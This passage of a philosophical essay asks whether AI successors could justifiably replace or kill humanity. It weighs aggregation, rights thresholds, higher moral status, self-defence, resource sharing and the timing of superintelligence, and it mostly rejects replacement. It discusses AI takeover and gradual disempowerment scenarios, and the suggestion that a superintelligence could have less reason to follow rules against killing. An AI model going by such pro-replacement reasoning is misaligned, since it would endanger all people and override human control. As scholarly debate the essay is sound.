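A defender of replacement could argue that it would be a disaster if the successors never existed. But disasters ordinarily have victims, who lose something or end up badly off, and nobody is a victim merely because a machine was never built. People who think human extinction would be a disaster mainly because of the happy people who would never live can't easily give this reply, since by the same reasoning failing to create the machines would be a disaster too. They would have to count the successors' lives towards the threshold for violating rights, or find another explanation of why extinction would be bad, as Frick and Scheffler do.

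The threshold could also matter if artificial persons already existed. Suppose people were torturing trillions of conscious machines, would continue for centuries, and could be stopped only by killing every human. A threshold deontologist might have to permit the killing because it would avert a terrible harm. But that case involves rescuing existing persons, whereas Shiller and Faggella describe a chance to create better lives.

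### Which claims can be added together

Another way to limit the power of large numbers is to restrict which claims anyone may add up. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two common judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare a multitude a very minor harm, however large the multitude. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, explains both. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in five steps, which are roughly these:

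1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and anyone with nothing at stake has none.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the lower the level of well-being they would start from.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

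In the earlier example, Ana's remaining life is worth 2,400 units. Bo, the artificial person, would have a life worth 3,200 units but will exist only if someone kills Ana.

If Finneron-Burns is right at the first step that people who never exist have no interests, Bo has nothing at stake and only Ana has a claim, however many Bos there could be. Beard and Kaczmarek would allow Bo a claim, which competes with Ana's at the second step, assuming that she really has to die for him to exist.

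At the third step, if coming into existence counts as a gain of 3,200 units, Bo's claim is stronger than Ana's because he stands to gain more than she stands to lose. If he also counts as starting from zero, he is worse off than almost anyone alive, which strengthens his claim further. It then passes the test of relevance at step four, and at step five his claim alone outweighs hers.

So Voorhoeve's principle protects Ana only if a claim to exist is much weaker than the size of the gain suggests. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, finds it plausible that being brought into existence is a benefit, but a smaller one than, for example, being freed from extreme poverty. McMahan would also give Bo's claim little weight, because Bo has no present interest in living.

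Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, bases a test of relevance on Voorhoeve's explanation of his principle. People may give their own interests some extra weight. Losing one's legs is relevant to a stranger's death because a man may refuse to lose his legs to save the stranger's life. A sore throat is not relevant, because he may not let the stranger die to avoid one.

Bo can't take this test because he isn't there to refuse anything, but parents can take a version of it on a child's behalf. A mother may save her own child's life instead of a stranger's. Suppose, though, that a couple can save a drowning man only by missing the night they would have conceived a particular child. That child will never exist, but the couple will lose very little themselves because they will conceive a different child next month. Hardly anyone would think they may let the man drown for the first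 child's sake. This suggests that a claim to exist is not relevant to a claim against being killed.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, reaches a similar test by a different argument. A claim counts if we could sympathise with its holder's desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who wants to save her own legs rather than a stranger's life. Until Bo is built, he has no such desire for us to sympathise with.

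If claims to exist are irrelevant, even 10^58 of them don't outweigh Ana's claim to live. If they are relevant but only a tenth as strong as hers, the claims of 11 successors outweigh hers, and the claims of about 90 billion outweigh those of everyone alive. Voorhoeve also designed the principle for choosing whom to help, and killing Ana is worse than failing to save her. Someone who believes in rights would therefore demand a stronger justification than the five steps require.

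Curran shows that many future people's claims are weak even without these doubts about existence. She sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same kind of claim to help as people alive now. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research that reduces a risk of AI catastrophe for a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

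Before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, the research gives each of the 100 million people a tiny extra chance of survival, while treatment gives each patient a very large one. Curran compares this to crossing a dangerous road to help a choking child. Harry should cross despite a very small chance that a car will kill him, so a tiny risk of death isn't relevant when weighed against a large one. Judging by outcomes also favors the patients, because the catastrophe kills either everyone or nobody, and in nearly every outcome the research saves no one. Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects to save 50 others by letting them die, because he expects to save nobody. Curran concludes that he should treat the patients.

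Her argument rules out killing people for a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of filling the universe with happy machines. It is less effective against someone who is 90% sure that the machines will exist and have good lives. Heikkinen points out that it is unclear whether improving the future benefits the specific people who come to exist, or only gives each of a vast number of possible people a minute chance of benefiting. This may help her argument, because on the second description any particular successor's claim is tiny even if it is certain that somebody will build successors.

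Heikkinen uses the same ideas against the Stakes Principle, which says that constraints lose their force when enough value is at stake. He thinks the principle looks plausible because of the examples people choose. In one, a lie saves ten people from a murderer, and each of the ten has far more at stake than the murderer has in hearing the truth. In another, killing one person saves thousands, each with as much at stake as the victim. But if the principle were true, preventing enough broken fingernails would also justify letting someone die, because the total at stake would be enormous even though nobody has a serious complaint about a broken fingernail.

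In *The relevance view*, Mann, who defends limited aggregation, reports Tomlin's objection that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. If a doctor can save either 100 people in one ward or 50 people in another from losing a finger, she should choose the 100. But if each ward also has one dying patient she could save, the fingers are no longer relevant, because each is competing with a death. The choice becomes a tie, even though the two new patients seem to cancel out. This is a real difficulty for limited aggregation, but it does little to support the successors' case. Their best hope under the principle is still to show that a claim to exist is comparable to a claim not to be killed.

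### Rights as rules for doing good

For a consequentialist, none of these restrictions is fundamental. A traditional utilitarian who was sure that replacement would produce the most well-being would have to consider it right, as in Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth scenario.

Consequentialists can still value rights as rules of thumb. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge, unlimited powers of thought and no bias, who could work out the best act every time. Humans are ignorant and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do better by following simple rules such as not killing people.

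An advanced AI might resemble the archangel more than we do. If people should follow rules only because they calculate badly, a superintelligence that calculated well would have less reason to follow them. But its decisions would still depend on the values its makers had taught it, and nobody could check its predictions about the next million years. A wrongful extinction would also be irreversible, whereas people who wrongly refused to be replaced could reconsider in 50 years.

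Another defence of rights appeals to the benefits of having institutions that protect them. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that a person's right is something society ought to protect for the sake of general utility. For Mill, the main benefit was security. If surgeons were allowed to kill healthy patients for their organs, people would stop going to hospital, and the policy would cause more deaths than it prevented.

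Extinction seems to be an exception. A surgeon's murder leaves other patients who can lose their trust in doctors, but case 1 would leave no one to become afraid. If the killing came without warning, no one would fear it beforehand either. The usual argument from security, which forbids killing one person, would then give very little reason not to kill everyone.

The successors would need security too, however, because a rule that allowed humanity to be killed and replaced by a better population would also apply to them. Designers might improve on them within a few years. A civilisation of very happy machines would have to live with that threat or devote much of its effort to preventing improvements, and either would reduce the value that was supposed to justify the killing. The successors might avoid the problem by agreeing never to replace anyone again. If they all trusted the agreement,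 the consequentialist case against killing humanity would be much weaker, so this argument makes humans' protection depend on how the successors would behave after humanity is dead.

### Whether successors could have a higher moral status

Most people think it wrong to kill a person to save five others, but many would kill a pig to save one person. AI successors might have a higher moral status than us, just as we think we have a higher status than pigs. Nozick took this possibility seriously and imagined a scale with three kinds of status. Nobody may sacrifice beings with the first status for anyone else's sake. People may sacrifice beings with the second only for the sake of those higher up, and beings with the third for the sake of their equals as well. Nozick pointed out that if animals have the third status, we might have the second, though we like to think we have the first.

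McMahan explores the idea by imagining "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, are capable of greater well-being, and have psychological capacities further above ours than ours are above those of the highest animals. If sacrificing one person is justified only when it saves about 1,000 people, he thinks saving 900 or 950 supra-persons might be enough. Sacrificing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 people, or even 2,000. Alternatively, there could be a second threshold of moral status, with all ordinary persons equal below it and all supra-persons equal above it.

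Allen Buchanan rejected the second threshold in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), arguing that personhood is itself a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons and be accountable to others is a person, and being much better at these things doesn't make someone more than a person. People already differ greatly in intelligence, and we don't think more intelligent people have a stronger right to life.

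McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about improvements in the abilities we already have. But abilities such as self-consciousness seem to have emerged from improvements in what animals could do, and further improvements might produce something equally new. He suggests supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only think they have, or might directly experience others' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He also finds it suspicious that, in a world with supra-persons, the only line that mattered would be the one just below us. But he concedes that these speculations prove nothing.

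Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, agrees that higher moral statuses are possible. He thinks humans couldn't describe them adequately, just as a being below the level of persons couldn't describe personhood, and concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings with such a status. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Thomas Douglas sympathises with the claim that higher statuses are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion, because benefits might make up for the harms. Benefits could do so if the superior beings cured our diseases and lived alongside us, but they wouldn't help people those beings had killed.

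In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Douglas argues that Buchanan's reply fails and that ordinary people might become less immune to harm, meaning that others could permissibly harm them in more circumstances. But he adds that this need not make the overall distribution of immunity worse. For example, if a billion people lose a little immunity and a billion new beings have a great deal, average immunity may be higher. The people who lost some immunity could still object that nobody asked for their consent.

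A higher status might also affect who governs. Adults run political institutions that are too complicated for children to take part in, and few people think this wrongs the children. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas describes the suggestion that superior beings might likewise be entitled to introduce arrangements that ordinary people couldn't understand. This might excuse some of the loss of control in case 3, in which people lose land, energy and income to AI. But adults who exclude children from voting still owe them food and safety, so the analogy wouldn't excuse starvation.

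Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues almost the opposite of Agar and McMahan, that radical enhancement could lower a being's moral status. Humans are vulnerable partly because they have little control over their own mental states, and radically enhanced beings would probably have direct control over theirs. By this reasoning, an artificial successor that could switch off its own grief and pain would need less protection than we do.

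Even if McMahan's supra-persons are possible, his figures offer little support for replacement. At 900 supra-persons for each human, killing eight billion people could be justified only if it saved 7.2 trillion supra-persons from being killed. Creating them wouldn't count, because a being has no status before it exists. If supra-persons were as far above us in moral status as most people think we are above animals, they might need far less justification for killing us. McMahan observes that most people will kill an animal for a slightly better meal. But he thinks they are wrong to, and anyone who agrees can say that superior beings would be wrong to treat us the same way.

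### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams imagined a similar confrontation with benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death in 2003. The aliens know a great deal about humans, judge that we can't overcome our faults, conclude that the world would be better without us, and propose to remove us. Williams thought that if some humans took the aliens' side because they found the argument sound, the rest of us could fairly ask them, "Which side are you on?"

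Williams's reason was that there is no cosmic point of view from which it matters who is right. Humans value things from within human life, so giving special weight to being human isn't a prejudice like racism. A racist who says "they're black" has to invent further claims to justify himself, whereas people who help someone because "it's a human being" don't seem to need any. Williams added that anyone who tried to justify humanity's place in the world to a higher authority would end up deceiving themselves or hating humanity.

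Singer replied that people have asked the same question in wars and racial conflicts, usually to silence someone who thought their own side was wrong. If the aliens are as fair-minded and well-informed as Williams says, loyalty to our species is no reason to think they are mistaken. Grau, who defends Williams, reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) that Julian Savulescu also objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is and relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that view, even a perfect argument for stepping aside would give people no reason to do so if it didn't connect with anything they cared about.

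The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make the simpler objection that critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view. People who think animals matter as much as humans are also judging as human beings. They just disagree with Williams about what human beings should value.

These objections weaken Williams's appeal to loyalty, but each of the aliens' victims can still give a better reply, which is that the aliens have no right to kill her. This reply doesn't depend on species. A conscious machine could make it equally well if humans wanted to destroy it to make room for more humans. The dissenters in Singer's wars refused to help their own side wrong other people, whereas anyone who sides with Williams's aliens helps them kill people who have wronged nobody.

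The aliens might also reach a different conclusion if they were as moral as Williams imagines. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) discusses a different scenario, in which superior aliens consider experimenting on humans. It argues that moral beings would recognise all moral agents as equals, since even humans have thought of rules against interfering with less advanced civilisations. That is an argument about what the aliens ought to do, and many moral agents in human history have treated others as less than equal. If the aliens turned out to be malevolent, according to the article, only Williams's question would be left.

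### Whether people may resist

If replacing people by force violates their rights, they may defend themselves as they would against any other attack, using only force that is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Destroying a machine that feels nothing wrongs no one except perhaps its owner. If the successors are persons, people may fight only those taking part in the killing. People may not attack engineers or writers for supporting artificial successors, because these supporters are not carrying out an attack and others can stop them through argument, votes and law.

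The case is harder if the killing is justified. Philosophers often discuss a pilot who bombs a weapons factory in a just war, knowing that the explosion will kill some innocent villagers nearby. Suppose the bombing is justified because it will save many more lives. McMahan thinks the pilot has done nothing that makes him liable to be killed. But the villagers haven't done anything to lose their right to life either, and many people believe they may shoot the plane down if nothing else will save them.

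Jonathan Quong's *Killing in Self-Defense* (2009) suggests an explanation. He argues that people may give their own lives special weight, and so may sometimes kill an attacker who isn't to blame. Voorhoeve uses the same permission to decide which claims are relevant. If it extends to justified attackers, people could resist replacement even after accepting that the world would be better without them. Their reason would be that the lives at stake are their own, not that those lives are worth more than the successors'. The permission probably also covers defending one's children and friends, but it is less clear that it covers a bystander who has nothing to lose.

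In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him, so even a criminal whom the sovereign has justly condemned may fight the executioner. This right doesn't depend on the attacker being in the wrong, but it is only a liberty, so the executioner does no wrong by overpowering him. People who had only this right could fight the machines replacing them, but would have no grounds for complaint if they lost.

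Utilitarians have to reject all these permissions as fundamental moral principles. If replacement would produce the most well-being, resisting it, even by hiding one's children from the machines, would be wrong unless the resistance itself had better effects. Sutton's remark that "we should not resist" succession needs a premise of this kind. It isn't enough to show that the successors would be happier or more intelligent than we are, since most people don't think they must let someone happier or more intelligent take their lives.

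Resistance would rarely require violence. In case 2, in which AI or its owners prevent births by force, people could refuse the injections or find clean water. In case 3, they could vote for taxes on machines or keep farming their land after a solar company had bought it. In case 5, where most people freely choose artificial heirs, a couple who wanted humanity to continue could keep having children.

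## Whether the benefits require human extinction

A benefit can justify infringing a right only if nobody could get the benefit without the infringement. Philosophers call this the necessity condition. In Thomson's example, breaking open the box on the porch is justified because a child needs the drug inside and no other supply is within reach. If the child's father has the same drug in his car, the break-in violates the box owner's rights, however much good the drug would do. Replacement has to meet this condition even if a large enough benefit could, in principle, justify killing people.

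An alternative can matter even if it is not quite as good. If the box holds ten doses and the car holds nine, only the one extra dose counts in favour of the break-in. Similarly, if artificial beings could have most of the same future with people still alive, a defender of killing everyone can cite only the part of that future that the killing adds as justification.

Killing people might increase the benefits of replacement by preventing them from destroying or enslaving their AI successors. But successors powerful enough to kill eight billion people could presumably disarm them instead, which would infringe much less important rights. A stronger reason to think the benefits require extinction is that people may use resources the successors need.

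### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies for a world that contains super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than people can:

- A gives all resources to humans.
- B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

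They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view, and may be at least 90% as desirable as A to ordinary people. The first figure follows if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The second depends on digital minds making the world astronomically richer. If the economy grew a billionfold, 0.01% of it would make today's population 100,000 times richer. Owning all of it would make them 10,000 times richer still, but it is hard to see how they would use the additional wealth.

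With less growth, C could be a disaster. If the economy grew only a hundredfold, 0.01% of it would leave people with a hundredth of their present income, and many would starve. The economy would have to grow at least 10,000-fold for people to keep their present income. A safe agreement would therefore guarantee people a minimum amount as well as a percentage.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, partly as a hedge against moral error. Someone unsure about the total view would lose very little under C if that view is right, and would avoid a catastrophe if it is wrong. Shulman and Bostrom want people to plan for C before super-beneficiaries exist, because afterwards a simple utilitarian would have to hand over everything and let humanity perish once people were no longer useful. Many people who believe in rights would disagree with the utilitarian,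 because they think giving away one's own possessions is generous but optional, and taking other people's is wrong.

### How much people need

Shiller's point that resources are finite matters on Earth. Farmland covers about 4.8 billion hectares, roughly 9% of the planet's surface including the oceans. In the earlier example, successors with the whole Earth had a future worth 1,250 quadrillion units on the most optimistic assumptions, and humanity's was worth 50 quadrillion. If people kept 9% of the planet, the successors' future would be worth about 1,138 quadrillion, and humanity's 50 would bring the total to 1,188 quadrillion. Killing everyone would therefore produce only about 62 quadrillion units more than sharing.

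About two-thirds of farmland is pasture. If people gave up the pasture and lived on the remaining cropland, they would need about 3% of the Earth's surface. The successors would then lose 37.5 units, less than the 50 that humanity's future contributes, so killing everyone would make the world worse even on the total view. These figures rely on the example's invented probabilities and assume that machines could use every part of the planet equally well, but they show that scarcity doesn't automatically make it better to have no people.

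People need a much smaller share of the available energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts world supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, while Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's higher figure of 655. These totals equal an average of 19 to 21 terawatts, or about 2,400 watts per person.

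| Source of energy | Total power | Share that people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 174,000 terawatts | about 0.01% |
| Total output of the Sun | about 380 trillion terawatts | about one part in 20 trillion |

0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide slightly less energy than people use now, while 0.01% of the Sun's output would provide nearly two billion times what people use now. Machines working in space could leave people all the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Raw materials might be a tighter limit, since Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, but machines could use the other half, as well as moons and asteroids.

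People may use more energy in the future than they do now. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, the world used 1.3% more energy that year than in 2024. If consumption kept growing at that rate, in about 700 years people would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A permanent division would therefore require people, like machines, to limit their growth eventually.

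Shiller accepts that a token number of people could remain. If machines had the Sun's energy, today's entire human population would be a token number by comparison. He also suggests that a large artificial population could use some of Earth's resources while the rest of the planet returned to its natural state, in which case it could also leave some land for people.

### The last fraction

A strict maximiser would still prefer B, however small the human share. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. At 10^17 operations a second for each simulated brain, the Sun could support 10^25 digital people at once. Even the energy people use now would support about 500 billion of them, or 60 for each person alive. If their lives would be happy, the total view gives a reason to take that energy.

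Someone who fully accepts the total view can't dismiss those 500 billion lives as negligible, but must also count the risk of trying to kill everyone. If a war against humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the successors' future in the solar system, the expected loss would be about 20 million times what the successors would gain by taking the energy people use. Under policy C, where people keep 0.01% of everything, a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin would cancel the gain.

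For someone who believes in rights, the last fraction of the benefits would have to justify eight billion deaths by itself, because it is all that the killing would add. It could not do so under most views that limit how far different people's claims can be added together, or that count only prevented harms towards the threshold for overriding a right.

### Whether a small share would last

People who depended on more powerful beings might not keep their share for long. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors then found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. An agreement with machines could fail in the same way if they later found a use for human territory.

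Shulman and Bostrom recognise this danger. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and will design later generations to do the same. People's safety would then depend on the machines' values instead of on human strength. This would work only if designers knew how to instil those values and later generations preserved them, and nobody has shown that either is possible.

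It may also be wrong to design minds to consent to an arrangement that benefits their designers. Many people would object to a government that altered embryos so that the children grew up content to serve an aristocracy. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a machine has no natural preferences to leave alone, because its programmers have to choose them. They add that a mild preference for protecting people need not interfere with the rest of the machine's life. This is a fair defence of making machines that respect human beings, as parents try to teach their children to do, but it is less convincing as a defence of making machines that never question how much they receive.

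If humans would be insecure living alongside overwhelmingly powerful machines, that is a good reason not to give machines such power. It does little to justify choosing extinction, which would make the feared loss certain, just as a landlord who might evict a tenant next year does not help her by evicting her today.

Competition could erode the human share even if the machines kept every agreement. Software is quick to copy, so digital workers could multiply until wages fell to what it costs to run one, which may be far too little to keep a person alive. A universal basic income wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a fixed fund is split equally among eight billion people and a million digital minds, and the number of digital minds doubles every month. After 20 months there would be about a trillion of them, and each person's payment would have fallen by more than 99%. If the fund were instead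 spent wherever it did the most good, it might go to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose political influence in the same process. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every digital mind had a vote, machines could outnumber human voters enormously and rewrite the property laws.

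They reply that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict its use, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. Rules like these would not discriminate against machines, because people would accept them for themselves in the same circumstances. People could also receive income from land and shares that they could not sell, so that they didn't depend on wages.

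A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gets unusually large benefits from resources, but then cite rapid reproduction as one way to become one. Having many copies gives a group a large combined claim without giving any member a stronger one. If the danger comes mainly from numbers, people can limit it by limiting how many minds anyone creates, which takes nothing from minds that don't yet exist.

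### Survival without self-government

Under C, people might be rich and safe but have no say in how the world was run. If humanity has a right to govern itself, wealth and safety would not satisfy that right.

This is a moral objection to C, but it doesn't show that C is as bad as B, which would take people's lives as well as their self-government. The necessity condition also applies to lesser infringements. If machines need control of the asteroid belt to prosper, that doesn't justify taking over schools in Kenya. People could keep their own laws, courts and borders within their share, as small countries do beside large ones, and make decisions jointly with the machines when both sides were affected. People could also refuse to create the successors until they had agreed on such terms. That would be policy A for the time being, and it would infringe nobody's rights, because the super-beneficiaries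 would not exist.

### What waiting would cost

If people might someday agree to give up most of the world's resources, or learn which machines are conscious, anyone who forces AI replacement on humanity now has to explain why the benefits can't be delayed.

Bostrom argues that, on the total view, safety matters far more than speed. He estimates that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would mean the loss of about 10^38 possible digital lives, or 10^29 a second. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay would waste only a small part of the time available. He calculates that reducing the risk of losing this future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

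If the future will last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point risk of losing everything. A delay of a century loses only one ten-millionth. If a century of research raised the chance that the successors were conscious from 50% to 51%, the expected value of their future would rise by 2%, about 200,000 times the loss from waiting.

Bostrom's calculation works only if waiting is reasonably safe. If humanity has a 1% chance of destroying itself each century, a century's delay would lose about 1% of the future instead of one ten-millionth. The same research would still be worth waiting for, but its benefit would be only twice the loss from waiting. If people never agreed to any successors, their refusal would be a permanent loss on the total view, not a delay. Even so, it wouldn't follow that anyone had to kill them, because successors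 who took what they needed and left people alive would secure nearly all the value.

### People who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might find cures that would save many of them. In a 2026 paper on timing that considers only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen their lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

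Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. His formula is:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. The table, from the online version of Bostrom's paper, gives some of the results.

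| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People should launch early if research achieves very little, because waiting gains them almost nothing. They should also launch fairly early if research works very fast, because they soon have most of the benefit. The best wait depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. With 50% initial risk and 1% progress, discounting each later year by 3% changes it from zero to 29 years.

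The model also overstates the death rate. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually. The real rate is about 0.77%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With that rate, the best wait at 20% initial risk and 10% progress rises from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less because the population would age in the meantime.

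In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest once the finished system is available for testing. He therefore favours developing the system quickly, then pausing briefly before releasing it, or for longer if tests reveal problems. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to hurry than healthy young people. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

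In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's calculations leave out what many people care about besides their own lifespans, including future generations. A majority vote would be far better than a decision by a few companies, though it wouldn't waive the claims of people who voted no.

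None of this gives living people a reason to hasten their own replacement. Bostrom's patient risks the operation because she might survive it, but replacement by an AI that killed everyone would offer living people no such chance.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Suppose replacing humanity is equally likely to make the world 100 units better or 100 units worse, and that a century of study would reveal which. Acting now has an expected value of zero, while waiting has an expected value of almost 50, because people could go ahead if the answer was favourable and refuse if it wasn't. If they acted now and it turned out to be a mistake, they couldn't reverse it.

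The gain would be smaller if the research gave only weak evidence about whether machines were conscious, and would disappear if nobody could ever find out. But people could learn other useful things in the meantime, including whether they wanted successors and whether machines kept their promises when they had the power to break them.

Waiting can also close off options. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, and people might destroy themselves before they reached a decision. Still, later generations could repeal a ban, even if it took them centuries, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

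Creating digital minds is hard to reverse too. Once a billion conscious machines exist, switching them off to correct a mistake might violate their rights, and their claims to land and energy would limit what people could do next. This is a reason to pursue the mixed policy slowly as well, and to create a few such minds before creating a vast population.

A defender of replacement might answer that human extinction could be reversible, because machines could store human DNA and grow new people if they later regretted it. That might restore the species, but it would not bring back any of the eight billion people the machines had killed.
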